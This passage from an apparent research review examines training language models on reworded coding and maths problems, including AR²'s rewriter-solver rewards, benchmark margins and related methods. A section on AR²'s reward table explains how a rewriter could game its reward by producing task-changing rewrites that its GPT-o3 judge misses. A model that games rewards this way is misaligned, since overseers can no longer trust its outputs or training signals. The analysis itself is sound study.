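A match can also mislead the solver. In one problem, Igor wants to reach a point on a line as soon as possible, by walking or boarding a tram that runs back and forth. SolveRank matched it with a problem about polar bears whose boat moves across a grid with the wind. Both ask for the earliest arrival, but the solutions differ. With this example in its prompt, GPT-3.5 only compared the directions of travel and didn't work out when the tram would pass.

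### Recognising the wrong problem

Solvers can make the same kind of mistake without help. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling and packing. In one set-up, the models wrote Python programs that stated the variables and constraints and left the search to OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software. The researchers then examined 750 answers that violated the problem's rules, drawn from the 12 problems with the most such failures.

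They attribute 120 of the 750 (16%) to what they call associative recall, in which a model identifies a familiar type of problem before it has taken in all the constraints. Their main example is the travelling purchaser problem. A buyer must buy a list of goods from several towns at the lowest total cost, including travel, and may skip any town that isn't needed. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote programs that made the buyer visit every town, as in the travelling salesman problem. If the nearest town sold everything at the lowest price, these programs would still send the buyer to all the others.

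The code clearly shows the error, but the 16% is less certain. All 120 failures come from two problems, and the researchers assigned half of the travelling purchaser failures to this cause and half to missing constraints. The researchers also say that an unnecessary restriction should lead to a valid but suboptimal answer, whereas the audit covered answers that broke a rule. So the full tour may not be why the checker rejected them. The prompts also included each problem's name, and "travelling purchaser" is a strong reminder of the travelling salesman.

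More often, the models left out one or two constraints from a long description (38% of failures) or misunderstood the output format (36%). In the remaining 10%, they misread special values in the input, such as a zero that meant a free road rather than a missing one.

To include false recognition in the formula, let w be the probability that the solver settles on the wrong problem, and assume that it then always fails. Accuracy becomes r × a + (1 − r − w) × b. In the earlier example, where recognition fell to 60%, a w of 20% would lower accuracy from 62% to 58%. The drop is larger when the solver could otherwise have solved the problem from the text. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with EHOP's inverted colouring problem fits this description.

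### Whether recognition counts as abstraction

Researchers disagree about whether a solver shows abstraction when it recognises the shopkeeper's problem and writes the textbook program from memory.

One view is that reducing a disguised problem to a known one is what abstraction means in computer science. A programmer who sees that an exam timetable is a graph colouring problem can ignore the students and rooms, keep the conflicts, and use existing software. We wouldn't say the programmer had failed to understand the problem because they didn't reinvent the colouring algorithm. Yeh and colleagues take this view when they describe gains on rewrites as gains in abstraction and reduction. There is a strong case for it, because finding the right reduction is often the hard part, and a stored solution is useless to someone who doesn't see that it applies.

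On the other view, a solver that recalls a stored program for a lightly reworded problem has shown only that it can still retrieve the program when the nouns change. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that models depend on such retrieval. They gave four reasoning models tasks that called for 20 well-known algorithms and prevented the models from writing the algorithms' names. The success rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. But the share of algorithms for which a model succeeded at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%, so the models could still solve most of the tasks.

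In a stronger test, Zhao and colleagues took one algorithm at a time, trained three smaller models to stop revealing what they knew about it, and then gave them a task that required it. For nine of the 20 algorithms, none of the models ever solved the task without hints. Kadane's algorithm, the one-pass method for finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers, was among the other 11, and the three models found a fast enough solution to its task in 82.8%, 96.1% and 98.4% of attempts. If the training really suppressed the memory, then a correct answer to the shopkeeper's problem doesn't have to come from a stored program.

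Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may have survived the training. The training could also damage other abilities. Gemma-4-12B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after the model lost the method for reversing the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a text-compression step. That method was among the nine that no model recovered, but given this damage, the failure is weak evidence that the models can't derive it.

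Another objection is that many real problems don't match any single textbook problem. Suppose the shopkeeper may leave out one bad day from the run. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the best choice is the whole list without the −5, which gives 8, but the textbook program returns 5. A correct program has to keep two totals for each day, one for the best run so far with nothing left out and one for the best run with a day left out. Recognising the original exercise helps, but the solver also has to change the textbook method.

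This variation is a known exercise, so it would be a poor test of originality. But it shows that a high score on rewrites of textbook problems doesn't measure whether a solver can adapt a standard solution, because a solver that recognises the kernel problem never has to. To measure that too, testers would need kernel problems that are new combinations of known ones.

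## Adversarial training on rewrites and its transfer results

If solvers fail disguised problems because they don't recognise them, training them on disguised problems might help. Yeh and colleagues tried this with *AR²*, which trains a rewriter and a solver against each other. They report that the solver improved on unseen programming problems and in a programming language absent from its training.

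The rewriter starts as Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, and the solver starts as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a code-specialised model from the same family. Both date from 2024 and are small, with about seven billion parameters each.

### How the two models take turns

Yeh and colleagues first train the rewriter alone, until it reliably produces versions that count as equivalent. The two models then alternate:

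1. The rewriter produces new versions of the kernel problems, and the current solver attempts them. The rewriter trains for 40 steps, with part of its reward depending on the solver's failures.
2. The updated rewriter produces more versions, and the solver trains on them for 100 steps.

The kernel problems are the 300 LeetCode problems that remained after the checks on tests and reference solutions. The solver writes C++ programs, which are graded on the original tests.

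Both models learn by *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. At each step, the model answers the same prompt many times (24 times for the solver and 21 for the rewriter), and every answer receives a reward. An answer's *advantage*, A, is its reward minus the average for the group. The update makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It does this by increasing the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers:

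min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further gain. This keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much in one step.

To save memory, Yeh and colleagues leave out a common penalty for moving far from the original model. They also don't divide the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which would give extra weight to problems where nearly every attempt had the same result.

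### The solver's rewards

The solver must put its reasoning and final program in separate, marked parts of the answer. It gains or loses 1 point for this format, 2 for compilation and 3 for the tests. Compilation is scored only if the format is right, and the tests are scored only if the program compiles.

| Solver's answer | Format | Compilation | Tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | +1 | +2 | +3 | 6 |
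| Compiles but fails a test | +1 | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| Doesn't compile | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Has the wrong format | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A program that passes all but one of the tests earns no more than one that fails them all. A program that doesn't compile earns the same as an answer in the wrong format, so correct formatting alone earns nothing extra.

If 6 of the 24 attempts pass, 12 fail a test and 6 don't compile, the average reward is (36 + 0 − 6)/24 = 1.25. The advantages are 4.75 for a correct program, −1.25 for a wrong one and −2.25 for one that doesn't compile.

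If all 24 attempts pass, or all 24 compile and fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. A useful rewrite is therefore one the solver sometimes gets right, but the rewriter's reward doesn't require this.

### The rewriter's rewards

The rewriter can earn up to 1 point for each of five things:

- a complete problem in the right format, with examples and limits
- a verdict from GPT-o3 that the rewrite is equivalent to the kernel problem
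- different wording from the kernel problem
- different wording from the previous round's rewrite
- the solver's failure.

The last three count only if GPT-o3 accepts the rewrite. To score the wording, Yeh and colleagues convert each text into a list of word weights, with rare words weighted more than common ones. They calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The reward is 1 minus the similarity.

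The totals in the table assume that a thorough rewrite has a similarity of 0.3 to the kernel problem and 0.4 to the previous version, and that a light edit has a similarity of 0.9 to both.

| Rewrite | Format | Judged equivalent | New wording (two rewards) | Solver fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete, but GPT-o3 rejects it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light edit, solver passes | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
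| Light edit, solver fails | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Thorough rewrite, solver passes | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Thorough rewrite, solver fails | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Rewrite that changes the task, GPT-o3 misses it, solver fails | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 4.3 |

The rewriter can earn up to 2 points for new wording but only 1 for making the solver fail. In this example, a thorough rewrite that the solver passes even earns slightly more than a light edit that it fails. This may explain why, as Yeh and colleagues noticed, the rewriter kept turning problems into graph problems. Words such as "node", "edge" and "path" make a text look different from a problem about a list, whether or not they hide its structure well. The novelty reward probably does little to stop this because it compares each rewrite only with the previous one, so the rewriter could return to an older vocabulary two rounds later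 without penalty.

Yeh and colleagues describe the rewrites as "narrative-rich", but no reward measures whether a rewrite tells a story, and none of their published examples tells one. Three of the examples turn a list into a graph, and two others are short paraphrases that the researchers present as mistakes.

### When a faulty rewrite pays

The last two rows of the table have the same total. If a rewrite changes the task and GPT-o3 doesn't detect the change, a solver that follows the new text will fail the old tests, and the rewriter will receive the point meant for writing a hard problem.

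A judge can miss most faulty rewrites and still make them earn less on average than valid ones. Suppose that GPT-o3 accepts every valid rewrite, and the solver fails 60% of valid rewrites and 95% of faulty ones. With the wording rewards of a thorough rewrite, a valid rewrite earns 3.9 points on average. A faulty one earns 4.25 if GPT-o3 accepts it and 1 if not. Faulty rewrites therefore earn less on average as long as GPT-o3 rejects more than about 11% of them.

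But training changes which mistakes the rewriter makes. If GPT-o3 nearly always misses one kind of change, rewrites of that kind earn more reward than valid ones, and training will make them more common. A judge that performs well on a random sample could therefore become less reliable as training goes on.

GPT-o3 also wrote the test generators and the reference solutions, so any mistake they share could affect its verdict on the rewrite. Yeh and colleagues mention no checks by people or by a different model.

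Yeh and colleagues publish two faulty rewrites of one problem, which asks how many words fit a puzzle. A word fits if it contains the puzzle's first letter and uses only letters from the puzzle. For the puzzle "abcdefg", the words "faced", "cabbage" and "baggage" all fit. One rewrite requires a word to contain every letter of the puzzle, and the other requires it to start with the puzzle's first letter. None of the three words fits either rule. Yeh and colleagues recommend stronger checks on meaning in future work.

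Another of their examples is faulty, although they call it equivalent. (The sublist problem that introduces the method has a similar fault.) The kernel problem concerns *subsequences*, which keep some of the numbers in a list, in order, and may skip others. In a good subsequence, neighbouring numbers differ by 1. The task is to add up the totals of all the good subsequences. For the list 1, 3, 2, the good subsequences are the three single numbers, the pair 1, 2 and the pair 3, 2, so the answer is 14.

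The first rewrite puts the numbers in a "path graph", a row of nodes each joined only to the next. The task is to find the sum of all valid paths. A path in such a graph can't skip a node, so the pair 1, 2 no longer counts and the answer is 11. A later version joins any two numbers that differ by 1. This allows the path 1, 2, 3, which isn't a subsequence of the list, and raises the answer to 20. But it also adds the word "subsequences" in brackets, so a reader might still get 14.

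During training, a solver that followed the first rewrite literally would earn 0 points for its program, while one that ignored the text and solved the LeetCode problem from memory would earn 6. Enough rewrites like this could teach a solver to rely on familiar patterns instead of the problem's wording, much as models in other experiments applied the usual colouring rule to an inverted problem. Yeh and colleagues don't report how many training rewrites were faulty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

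Other adversarial methods have some protection against such errors. In *SAGE*, one copy of a model sets a problem and another tries to solve it. The setter receives a positive reward only if it answers its own problem correctly and the other copy fails. This discourages impossible problems, but it wouldn't be enough for *AR²*, because the rewriter has seen the kernel problem and could answer from that instead of from the rewrite. A model that sees only the rewrite would have to do the check. It would be simpler to withhold the reward for difficulty unless the solver passes at least one of several attempts.

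*GAR* trains a problem composer and a solver together on theorems in Lean, whose proof checker tests each proof against the exact statement the solver received. If the composer changes a theorem's meaning, the new problem may be useless or unprovable, but the checker won't reject a correct proof of the new statement. In *AR²*, the problem text can differ in meaning from what the tests check, so the tests can reject a correct solution to the problem as written.

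### Small gains on three benchmarks

Yeh and colleagues compare *AR²* with the original solver and with a solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably on the plain kernel problems. The scores are pass@1 percentages, computed from 128 programs per problem.

| Benchmark | Language | Original model | Plain reinforcement learning | *AR²* | *AR²* minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
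| AtCoder | C++ | 18.28 | 19.11 | 20.32 | +1.2 |
| HumanEval | C++ | 85.32 | 87.75 | 88.57 | +0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Python | 18.66 | 18.96 | 19.65 | +0.7 |

*AR²* gained 2.0, 3.3 and 1.0 points over the original model, an improvement that Yeh and colleagues call substantial. But on HumanEval, plain reinforcement learning achieved three quarters of that gain without any rewrites, so the last column is a better measure of what the rewrites added.

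How much these differences mean depends on how many problems each benchmark contains. HumanEval has 164. The other two sets use LiveCodeBench problems from September 2024 to January 2025, and their sizes have to be estimated. The LiveCodeBench (2024) notes list 713 problems in the release through September 2024 and 880 in the release through January 2025, an increase of 167. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) reports 279 problems for a slightly longer period, from August 2024 to February 2025. The set that Yeh and colleagues used therefore probably has between 167 and 279 problems.

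*LiveCodeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, took 267 of its problems, about 52%, from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. If that share stayed the same, the AtCoder set has between 87 and 146 problems. On all three benchmarks, the gain over plain reinforcement learning then amounts to solving one or two more problems.

Luck in sampling the programs probably isn't the reason. In *Multi-LCB*, a version of LiveCodeBench in 12 programming languages, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) ran the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder ten times, and its Python scores had a spread of 0.6 points. The average of 128 such runs would have a spread of about 0.05 points.

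The choice of problems matters much more. Suppose the *AR²* solver and the plain one have the same success rate on nine problems out of ten, and differ by 20 percentage points, in either direction, on the tenth. The standard deviation of the differences is about 6.3 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 6.3/√n for n problems. The table shows this margin and a more cautious one, based on Wang's estimate that two typical models have to differ by at least 2 points on HumanEval to be told apart, even with many attempts per problem.

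| Benchmark | Estimated problems | Gain over plain training | Margin if the solvers are very similar | Margin for two typical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 87–146 | 1.2 | 1.0–1.3 | 2.1–2.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 167–279 | 0.7 | 0.7–1.0 | 1.5–2.0 |

The two solvers started from the same model, so the smaller margins are probably more accurate. Even so, only the AtCoder gain might exceed its margin, and only if that set has more than about 100 problems. Yeh and colleagues could calculate the true margins from their per-problem results, but they report none.

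These margins also don't include differences between training runs. Reinforcement learning involves many random choices, and training the same model again could change its score by as much as the gains in the table. Yeh and colleagues give a single score for each method. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, although Yeh and colleagues say they have released their dataset. If it includes the rewrites, other researchers could check how many are equivalent.

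### Grading errors and overlapping problems

When gains are this small, minor faults in a benchmark matter. According to LiveCodeBench's notes, time limits alone can move scores by up to half a point. *GVS5H* (2026) describes two more defects that make the Python evaluator reject correct programs. One affects how programs read their input. The other is that the answer key stores only one answer for some problems with several valid answers, which affected 4 of the 100 problems examined. Correcting these defects raised some models' scores more than others'.

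Such errors don't necessarily cancel out when comparing two solvers. If training changes how a solver reads input, or which of several valid answers it tends to print, its score can change without its programs getting better. In a set of 167 problems, going from always failing one problem to always passing it adds 0.6 points, nearly the whole LiveCodeBench gain. The AtCoder and HumanEval programs are in C++, so the fault in reading Python input can't affect them.

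The three benchmarks are also not independent, because the AtCoder problems come from the LiveCodeBench set. If *AR²* happened to help with a few of those problems, the gain could appear in both rows.

Training and test problems may overlap as well. LiveCodeBench takes many of its problems from LeetCode, the source of all the training problems, and Yeh and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. The kernel problem about good subsequences appears to come from a LeetCode contest in November 2024, within the test period. Any overlap would probably help both trained solvers, but *AR²* might benefit more if it practised each problem more often.

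The AtCoder result avoids this worry. It also avoids most of the concern about contamination, since Ivanova and colleagues give an approximate training cutoff of March 2024 for the larger models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The solver improved on fairly new problems from a site that supplied none of its training problems, and its other two scores rose too. This makes a small benefit from *AR²* more likely than none, and there is no sign that the rewrites made the solver worse at ordinary programming. The results don't establish how large the benefit is or what caused it.

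### Whether the solver learned abstraction

Yeh and colleagues attribute the gains to abstraction, but they don't report how well any of the solvers did on rewrites. If training taught the solver to recognize the underlying computation in a rewritten problem, its presentation gap should shrink on rewrites of kernel problems that it never trained on. For example, suppose a solver starts at 40% on kernel problems and 30% on rewrites. If it improves to 42% and 40%, the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2. If it improves to 42% and 32%, it has become slightly better at programming, but rewriting a problem still lowers its accuracy by 10 points.

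The benchmarks can't replace this measurement. HumanEval's short programming exercises state fairly directly what a function should do, so a model has little disguise to remove. AtCoder and LiveCodeBench problems require more interpretation but also harder algorithms, so a higher score could come from better interpretation or better algorithmic skill.

Yeh and colleagues also cite the reward curves from training as evidence. The rewriter's reward was high at first and the solver's was low, then the solver adapted and both curves levelled off. They argue that this pattern might reflect memorisation in ordinary reinforcement learning, but that here it reflects "genuine abstraction learning".

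The solver could produce the same curves by memorising its training problems. Every rewrite comes from one of 300 kernel problems, and rewriting doesn't change the correct program. After several rounds, the solver might learn which of the 300 programs to write when it sees certain clues. That could count as recognition, but it wouldn't necessarily help with other problems. Testing the solver on rewrites of kernel problems kept out of training would distinguish memorisation from recognition that transfers to new problems.

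The gains also have explanations that don't involve abstraction. A solver that passes a kernel problem on all 24 attempts learns nothing more from it. If a rewrite reduces this to 12 passes and 12 wrong answers, the advantages are +3 and −3, and the solver can learn from the problem again. With only 300 problems, this could matter a good deal. Perhaps any change that made the problems harder would work just as well.

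Varied wording might also help the solver, as varied examples do in many kinds of training, or the *AR²* solver may have trained for longer. The two solvers had the same settings for temperature, answer length and number of attempts, but Yeh and colleagues don't report how many rounds *AR²* went through or the total number of updates for either solver.

Several further training runs could separate these explanations, with the same number of updates in each.

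| Solver's training problems | What *AR²*'s lead over this solver would show |
|---|---|
| The kernel problems, repeated | The benefit isn't just from longer training |
| Plain paraphrases of the kernel problems | Varied wording alone isn't enough |
| A fixed set of checked rewrites | Adapting the rewrites to the solver helps |
| Rewrites by a rewriter with no reward for the solver's failure | Seeking out the solver's weaknesses helps |

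*AR²* has no such controls. Its comparison with plain reinforcement learning changes the wording, the difficulty and possibly the amount of training all at once.

Training could also target abstraction more directly. *AR²* rewards only the final program, so the solver never has to state the kernel problem it has found. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2026) trains models to abstract grade-school mathematics problems, which makes it easier to pass the calculation to a symbolic tool. The aim is to prevent the drops in accuracy that occur when names or numbers change or when someone adds a distracting clause. A similar method for programming could ask the solver to restate the problem plainly before writing code, and reward an accurate restatement. Someone would still have to judge whether the restatement was equivalent to the original problem.

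### From C++ to Python

The solver trained only on C++, but its score on LiveCodeBench in Python also rose by 1.0 point. The original model already solved 18.66% of these problems, so the ability that Yeh and colleagues describe as "emergent cross-language reasoning" was there before training. Only the increase might have transferred from C++, and plain reinforcement learning without rewrites produced 0.3 points of it.

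Transfer between these two languages would also be unsurprising in this family of models. Ivanova and colleagues found that the larger models were about equally good at both languages, though they didn't test the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Model | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 22.0% | 21.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 24.7% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% |

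The last row shows that skill in one programming language doesn't always carry over to another. According to Ivanova and colleagues, OpenReasoning-Nemotron wasn't explicitly trained on multiple programming languages. It was by far the best of the three models at Python but could barely solve the same problems in Rust. Testing *AR²* in Rust or another less common language would therefore be more informative than testing it in Python.

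In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning on Codeforces problems in one programming language, then tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the test language steadily improved the scores. Training in a different language helped little and sometimes lowered the scores, when averaged over ten training languages.

So even if the Python gain from *AR²* is real, reinforcement learning doesn't always produce such a gain. But the experiments differ in several ways. Go, PHP and Ruby are less common in training data than Python, and the models come from different families. Wu and colleagues avoided Qwen because earlier research had suggested that its training data contained coding benchmarks.

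They also improved transfer by training the model, before the reinforcement learning, on solutions to 3,111 problems, each solved in all eight chosen languages. A larger model translated the programs from Python, and the researchers kept only translations that passed the tests. When the reinforcement learning used C++, this preparation gave the best results in the three new languages. It did better than a mixture that had equal amounts of each language but no problem in more than one language. So the model benefited from seeing the same computation in several languages, as well as from seeing more languages. Unlike *AR²*, which varies the problem statement, this method varies the program.

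Yeh and colleagues could test their claim more directly by scoring each solver on the same AtCoder problems in both languages. The C++ score covers only the AtCoder problems, while the Python score covers the whole LiveCodeBench set, so the gains of 2.0 and 1.0 points over the original model don't show how much of the improvement carried over to Python. Yeh and colleagues could also train a solver in Python with the same rewrites. Wu and colleagues point out that the tests for their own programming tasks work in any language because they consist only of inputs and outputs, so anyone who wants a better Python solver can train it directly in Python.

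## Other training on rewritten problems

Yeh and colleagues don't show whether the rewrites in *AR²* teach a solver more than plain paraphrases would, or whether the trained solver does better on new rewrites. Other training experiments address parts of both questions. Most use mathematics problems, but MIMIC, a method from *The Imitation Game*, starts from programming contest problems. That paper also found that new stories raised a model's accuracy on contest problems.

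### From contest problems to exam questions

MIMIC trains a solver to work out the answer for one given input, without writing a program. The researchers took 10,008 Codeforces problems, each with a program that the site had accepted. The model Qwen3.5-27B then turned the problems into exam questions in four steps.

1. It strips each problem down to its kernel and assigns it to one of five types, such as exact calculation or following rules step by step.
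2. It wraps the kernel in a passage from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The passage has to suit the type of problem. A string problem needs continuous prose, for instance, while a simulation needs a passage about some process with stages. A second edit blends the passage and the task into one story. Each problem gets 20 stories.
3. It reads the accepted program, lists the points where the program's behaviour can change, and writes inputs that target them. Running the program on these inputs gives the correct answers.
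4. It adds print statements that record intermediate values as the program runs, then turns this record into step-by-step reasoning in the language of the story.

In one question, an archive has to join the codes zb, f, z, qk and q into the string that comes first alphabetically. Sorting the codes alphabetically gives fqqkzzb, but putting qk before q and zb before z gives the correct answer, fqkqzbz, which comes earlier. The program's record contains the correct order, and the written reasoning explains the comparisons that determine it.

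Using a real program should prevent most calculation mistakes, but the program, like any reference solver, can't check whether the story describes the right problem. The automatic check before the reasoning in step 4 compares the program's output with an answer the same program produced earlier, so it would miss a story that changed a rule.

The selection of questions for reinforcement learning gives some protection against questions whose text contradicts their stored answer. The researchers kept about 10,000 questions that the untrained model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, and the model would usually fail all eight attempts on a contradictory question. They describe no such filter for the 114,000 examples used in supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions.

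### Wrapped problems against raw ones

The most relevant comparison trains the same model on wrapped problems and on raw Codeforces problems. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | General reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 64.2 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, wrapped problems | 62.7 | 69.0 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, raw problems | 56.5 | 65.1 | 42.1 |
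| Supervised, wrapped problems | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.2 |
| Supervised, raw problems | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 |

(The paper also gives 47.2 for the coding score after supervised training on wrapped problems, because it lists two different results for one of the tests.)

The researchers conclude that contest wording teaches a model to rely on programming patterns, while stories teach it to reason. The very large gaps after supervised training are weak evidence for this. By default, the supervised "wrapped" data is half MIMIC and half NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of worked mathematics solutions. The researchers added the mathematics because training on a single source makes models forget other skills. They don't say whether they added it to the raw problems too. If they didn't, the 21.6-point gap in mathematics could come mostly from the missing solutions. It is also unclear what reasoning the raw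 examples contained.

Reinforcement learning gives a better comparison, because the wrapped condition contains no added mathematics and the solver has to produce its own reasoning. Both conditions also put specific inputs into the text in the same way. But each kernel problem had up to 20 different stories, so the wrapped problems were more varied. The researchers also selected the wrapped problems for moderate difficulty, and don't say whether they did the same for the raw ones. Variety or difficulty could explain some of the advantage.

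Nearly half of the 6.2-point gap in general reasoning comes from DROP, one of the six tests, which asks questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a paragraph. The model scored 58.3% on DROP after training on wrapped problems and 41.2% after training on raw ones. Wrapped problems also hide numbers in prose, so they are good practice for this format.

Another of the six tests consists of 4,695 held-out questions from MIMIC itself. Without this test, reinforcement learning on wrapped problems raises the general-reasoning average by 2.5 points instead of 3.8. Scores on the MIMIC questions rose from 40.6% to 51.3% after training on wrapped problems and to 45.1% after training on raw ones, so practice on contest wording improved performance on stories about two fifths as much as practice on stories did. To find out whether the presentation gap shrank, the researchers would also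 have to test each solver on the original wording of the same problems.

The coding gains are hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% on HumanEval both before and after reinforcement learning on wrapped problems, so the higher coding average came from other tests. That score is surprisingly low. The paper's settings for this model include a strong penalty for repeating earlier tokens, and programs have to repeat variable names. If the penalty applied in the coding tests, it could have distorted all the coding scores.

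Two larger models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, also did better in all three areas after reinforcement learning on wrapped problems than after the same training on raw ones. Training on raw problems wasn't always harmful, though. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's mathematics average from 54.5 to 58.2, while training on wrapped problems raised it to 64.2.

The paper also compares MIMIC with earlier methods, including CoE and TeaR. For Qwen3-4B, every CoE score is identical to the score for supervised training on raw Codeforces problems, and every TeaR score is identical to the score for reinforcement learning on them. The same is true for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Perhaps the researchers treated training on raw problems as their version of these methods, or perhaps someone copied the wrong rows. Either way, the CoE and TeaR scores add no independent evidence.

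### Stories compared with paraphrases

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, ran two of the controls that *AR²* lacks, although in mathematics. They had OpenAI's o3 rewrite each training problem from the MATH set in three ways without changing the answer:

- add a story background
- invent an abstract term for a central concept and restate the problem with it
- replace a number with a smaller problem that has to be solved first, so that "12" might become "the number of edges of a cube".

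They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures, keeping the total amount of training the same. The table shows the average score on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Originals only, repeated | 39.90 |
| Originals and plain paraphrases | 40.73 |
| Originals and stories | 40.95 |
| Originals and invented terms | 41.24 |
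| Originals and sub-problems | 41.53 |
| Originals and all three kinds of rewrite | 42.17 |

Longer training doesn't explain the gains. The model trained on the original problems had already scored 39.79 with a quarter as much training. But plain paraphrases gave most of the same benefit as stories, scoring only 0.22 points lower. Even that difference might be due to the rewriting model, since the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all three kinds of rewrite instead of o3, the average fell from 42.17 to 41.09.

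The harder rewrites also produced larger gains. A separate model solved 79.8% of the original problems, 77.3% of the stories, 76.9% of the versions with invented terms, and 72.0% of those with sub-problems.

Dai and colleagues show why difficulty affects learning in the standard form of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards. If a solver makes G attempts and gets a proportion p of them right, the sizes of its advantages add up to

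2G√(p(1 − p)).

For eight attempts, this is about 5.3 when seven are correct and 8 when four are correct. As with *AR²*, harder rewrites of nearly mastered problems could therefore help whether or not they disguise anything. The runs in the table used a modified method that removes this imbalance but then gives harder problems extra weight, so difficulty still affected training.

Training three other models on all three kinds of rewrite together gave similar gains, of 1.1 to 1.8 points over repeated originals. This is reasonable evidence that training on rewrites can improve results on ordinary mathematics problems. It isn't evidence that stories help by teaching abstraction, because paraphrases worked nearly as well and none of the six test sets consists of disguised problems.

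*ReverseMath* (2026) trains models on problems in which a known number is swapped with the answer. For example, "three boxes of four pens contain how many pens?" might become "how many boxes of four pens contain 12 pens?" Adding these reversed problems to the originals gave the best result in 14 of 24 comparisons, which included duplicating the originals to control for repetition. Since a reversed problem needs a different calculation, this tests practice with related problems rather than with rewrites.

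### Problems that change with the solver

In the experiments above, the training problems stay fixed. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) keep rewriting the training problems while the solver trains. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrites and solves the problems. The rewriting starts from templates for grade-school problems in GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which names and numbers can vary.

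In one example, a bank of fog covers 9 miles every 256 minutes, so it takes 8 × 256, or 2,048, minutes to cross a city 72 miles wide. The rewriter can set the problem in a scientific experiment or add an irrelevant sentence about rooftops without changing the answer. It can also change the problem's structure, for example by making the fog slow down, but then it has to calculate a new answer.

The method scores each problem by its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. The score is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. A new problem replaces an old one if both are in the same category, such as "scientific" or "economic", and the new one has a higher score.

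| Training | GSM-Symbolic | With one extra clause | With two extra clauses | MATH-500 | Varied new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
| Original templates | 85.4% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| Changed settings | 94.1% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| Changed settings and structure, with distractors | 94.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 89.0% |

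Training with only the setting changed clearly helped on similar problems, but did not clearly help on MATH-500 or the varied problems. The model trained with the full set of changes scored 1.6 points above the starting model on MATH-500 and 2.4 points above it on the varied problems, but the 95% margins of error are about 4 and 3 points. The evidence for transfer to other kinds of mathematics is therefore weak, though comparing the solvers problem by problem might narrow the margins.

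The comparison with ordinary training overstates the method's benefit. On problems with one extra clause, the solver trained on changed settings scored 20.7 points higher than the one trained on the original templates. Training on the templates lowered the model's score, which accounts for two thirds of that lead.

Many of the rewrites were also faulty. Röpke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the problems and stored answers from simulated runs. When the untrained model did the rewriting, GPT-5-mini judged 22.2% invalid if only settings were changed and 43.7% if all three kinds of change were allowed. With the trained models, the figures were 35.7% and 36.6%. A change of setting is supposed to leave the numbers and reasoning unchanged, so an error rate this high is a reason to doubt any method that relies on a model to preserve equivalence.

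The learnability score was meant to filter out such problems, since a solver should rarely reach a wrong stored answer. This worked with the untrained models, but with the trained models, problems with high scores were *more* likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger solver finds most valid problems easy, so faulty ones make up more of those that still look difficult. Training could also push the rewriter in *AR²* toward faulty problems, because part of its reward depends on the solver's failures.

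*Beyond Pass@1* (2025) uses a similar safeguard. A model writes new versions of problems from its own correct solutions, and accepts a version if its attempts can reach the original answer. This should remove most impossible problems, but it can't catch a version that the model misreads in the same way when writing and solving it.

Rewrites can also make problems easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) keeps a hard problem's answer the same but adds multiple-choice options or reveals part of the answer, so that a solver that always fails the original can sometimes solve the easier version and learn from it. The aim is to improve the solver's performance on the original problem.

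### Whether training brings invariance

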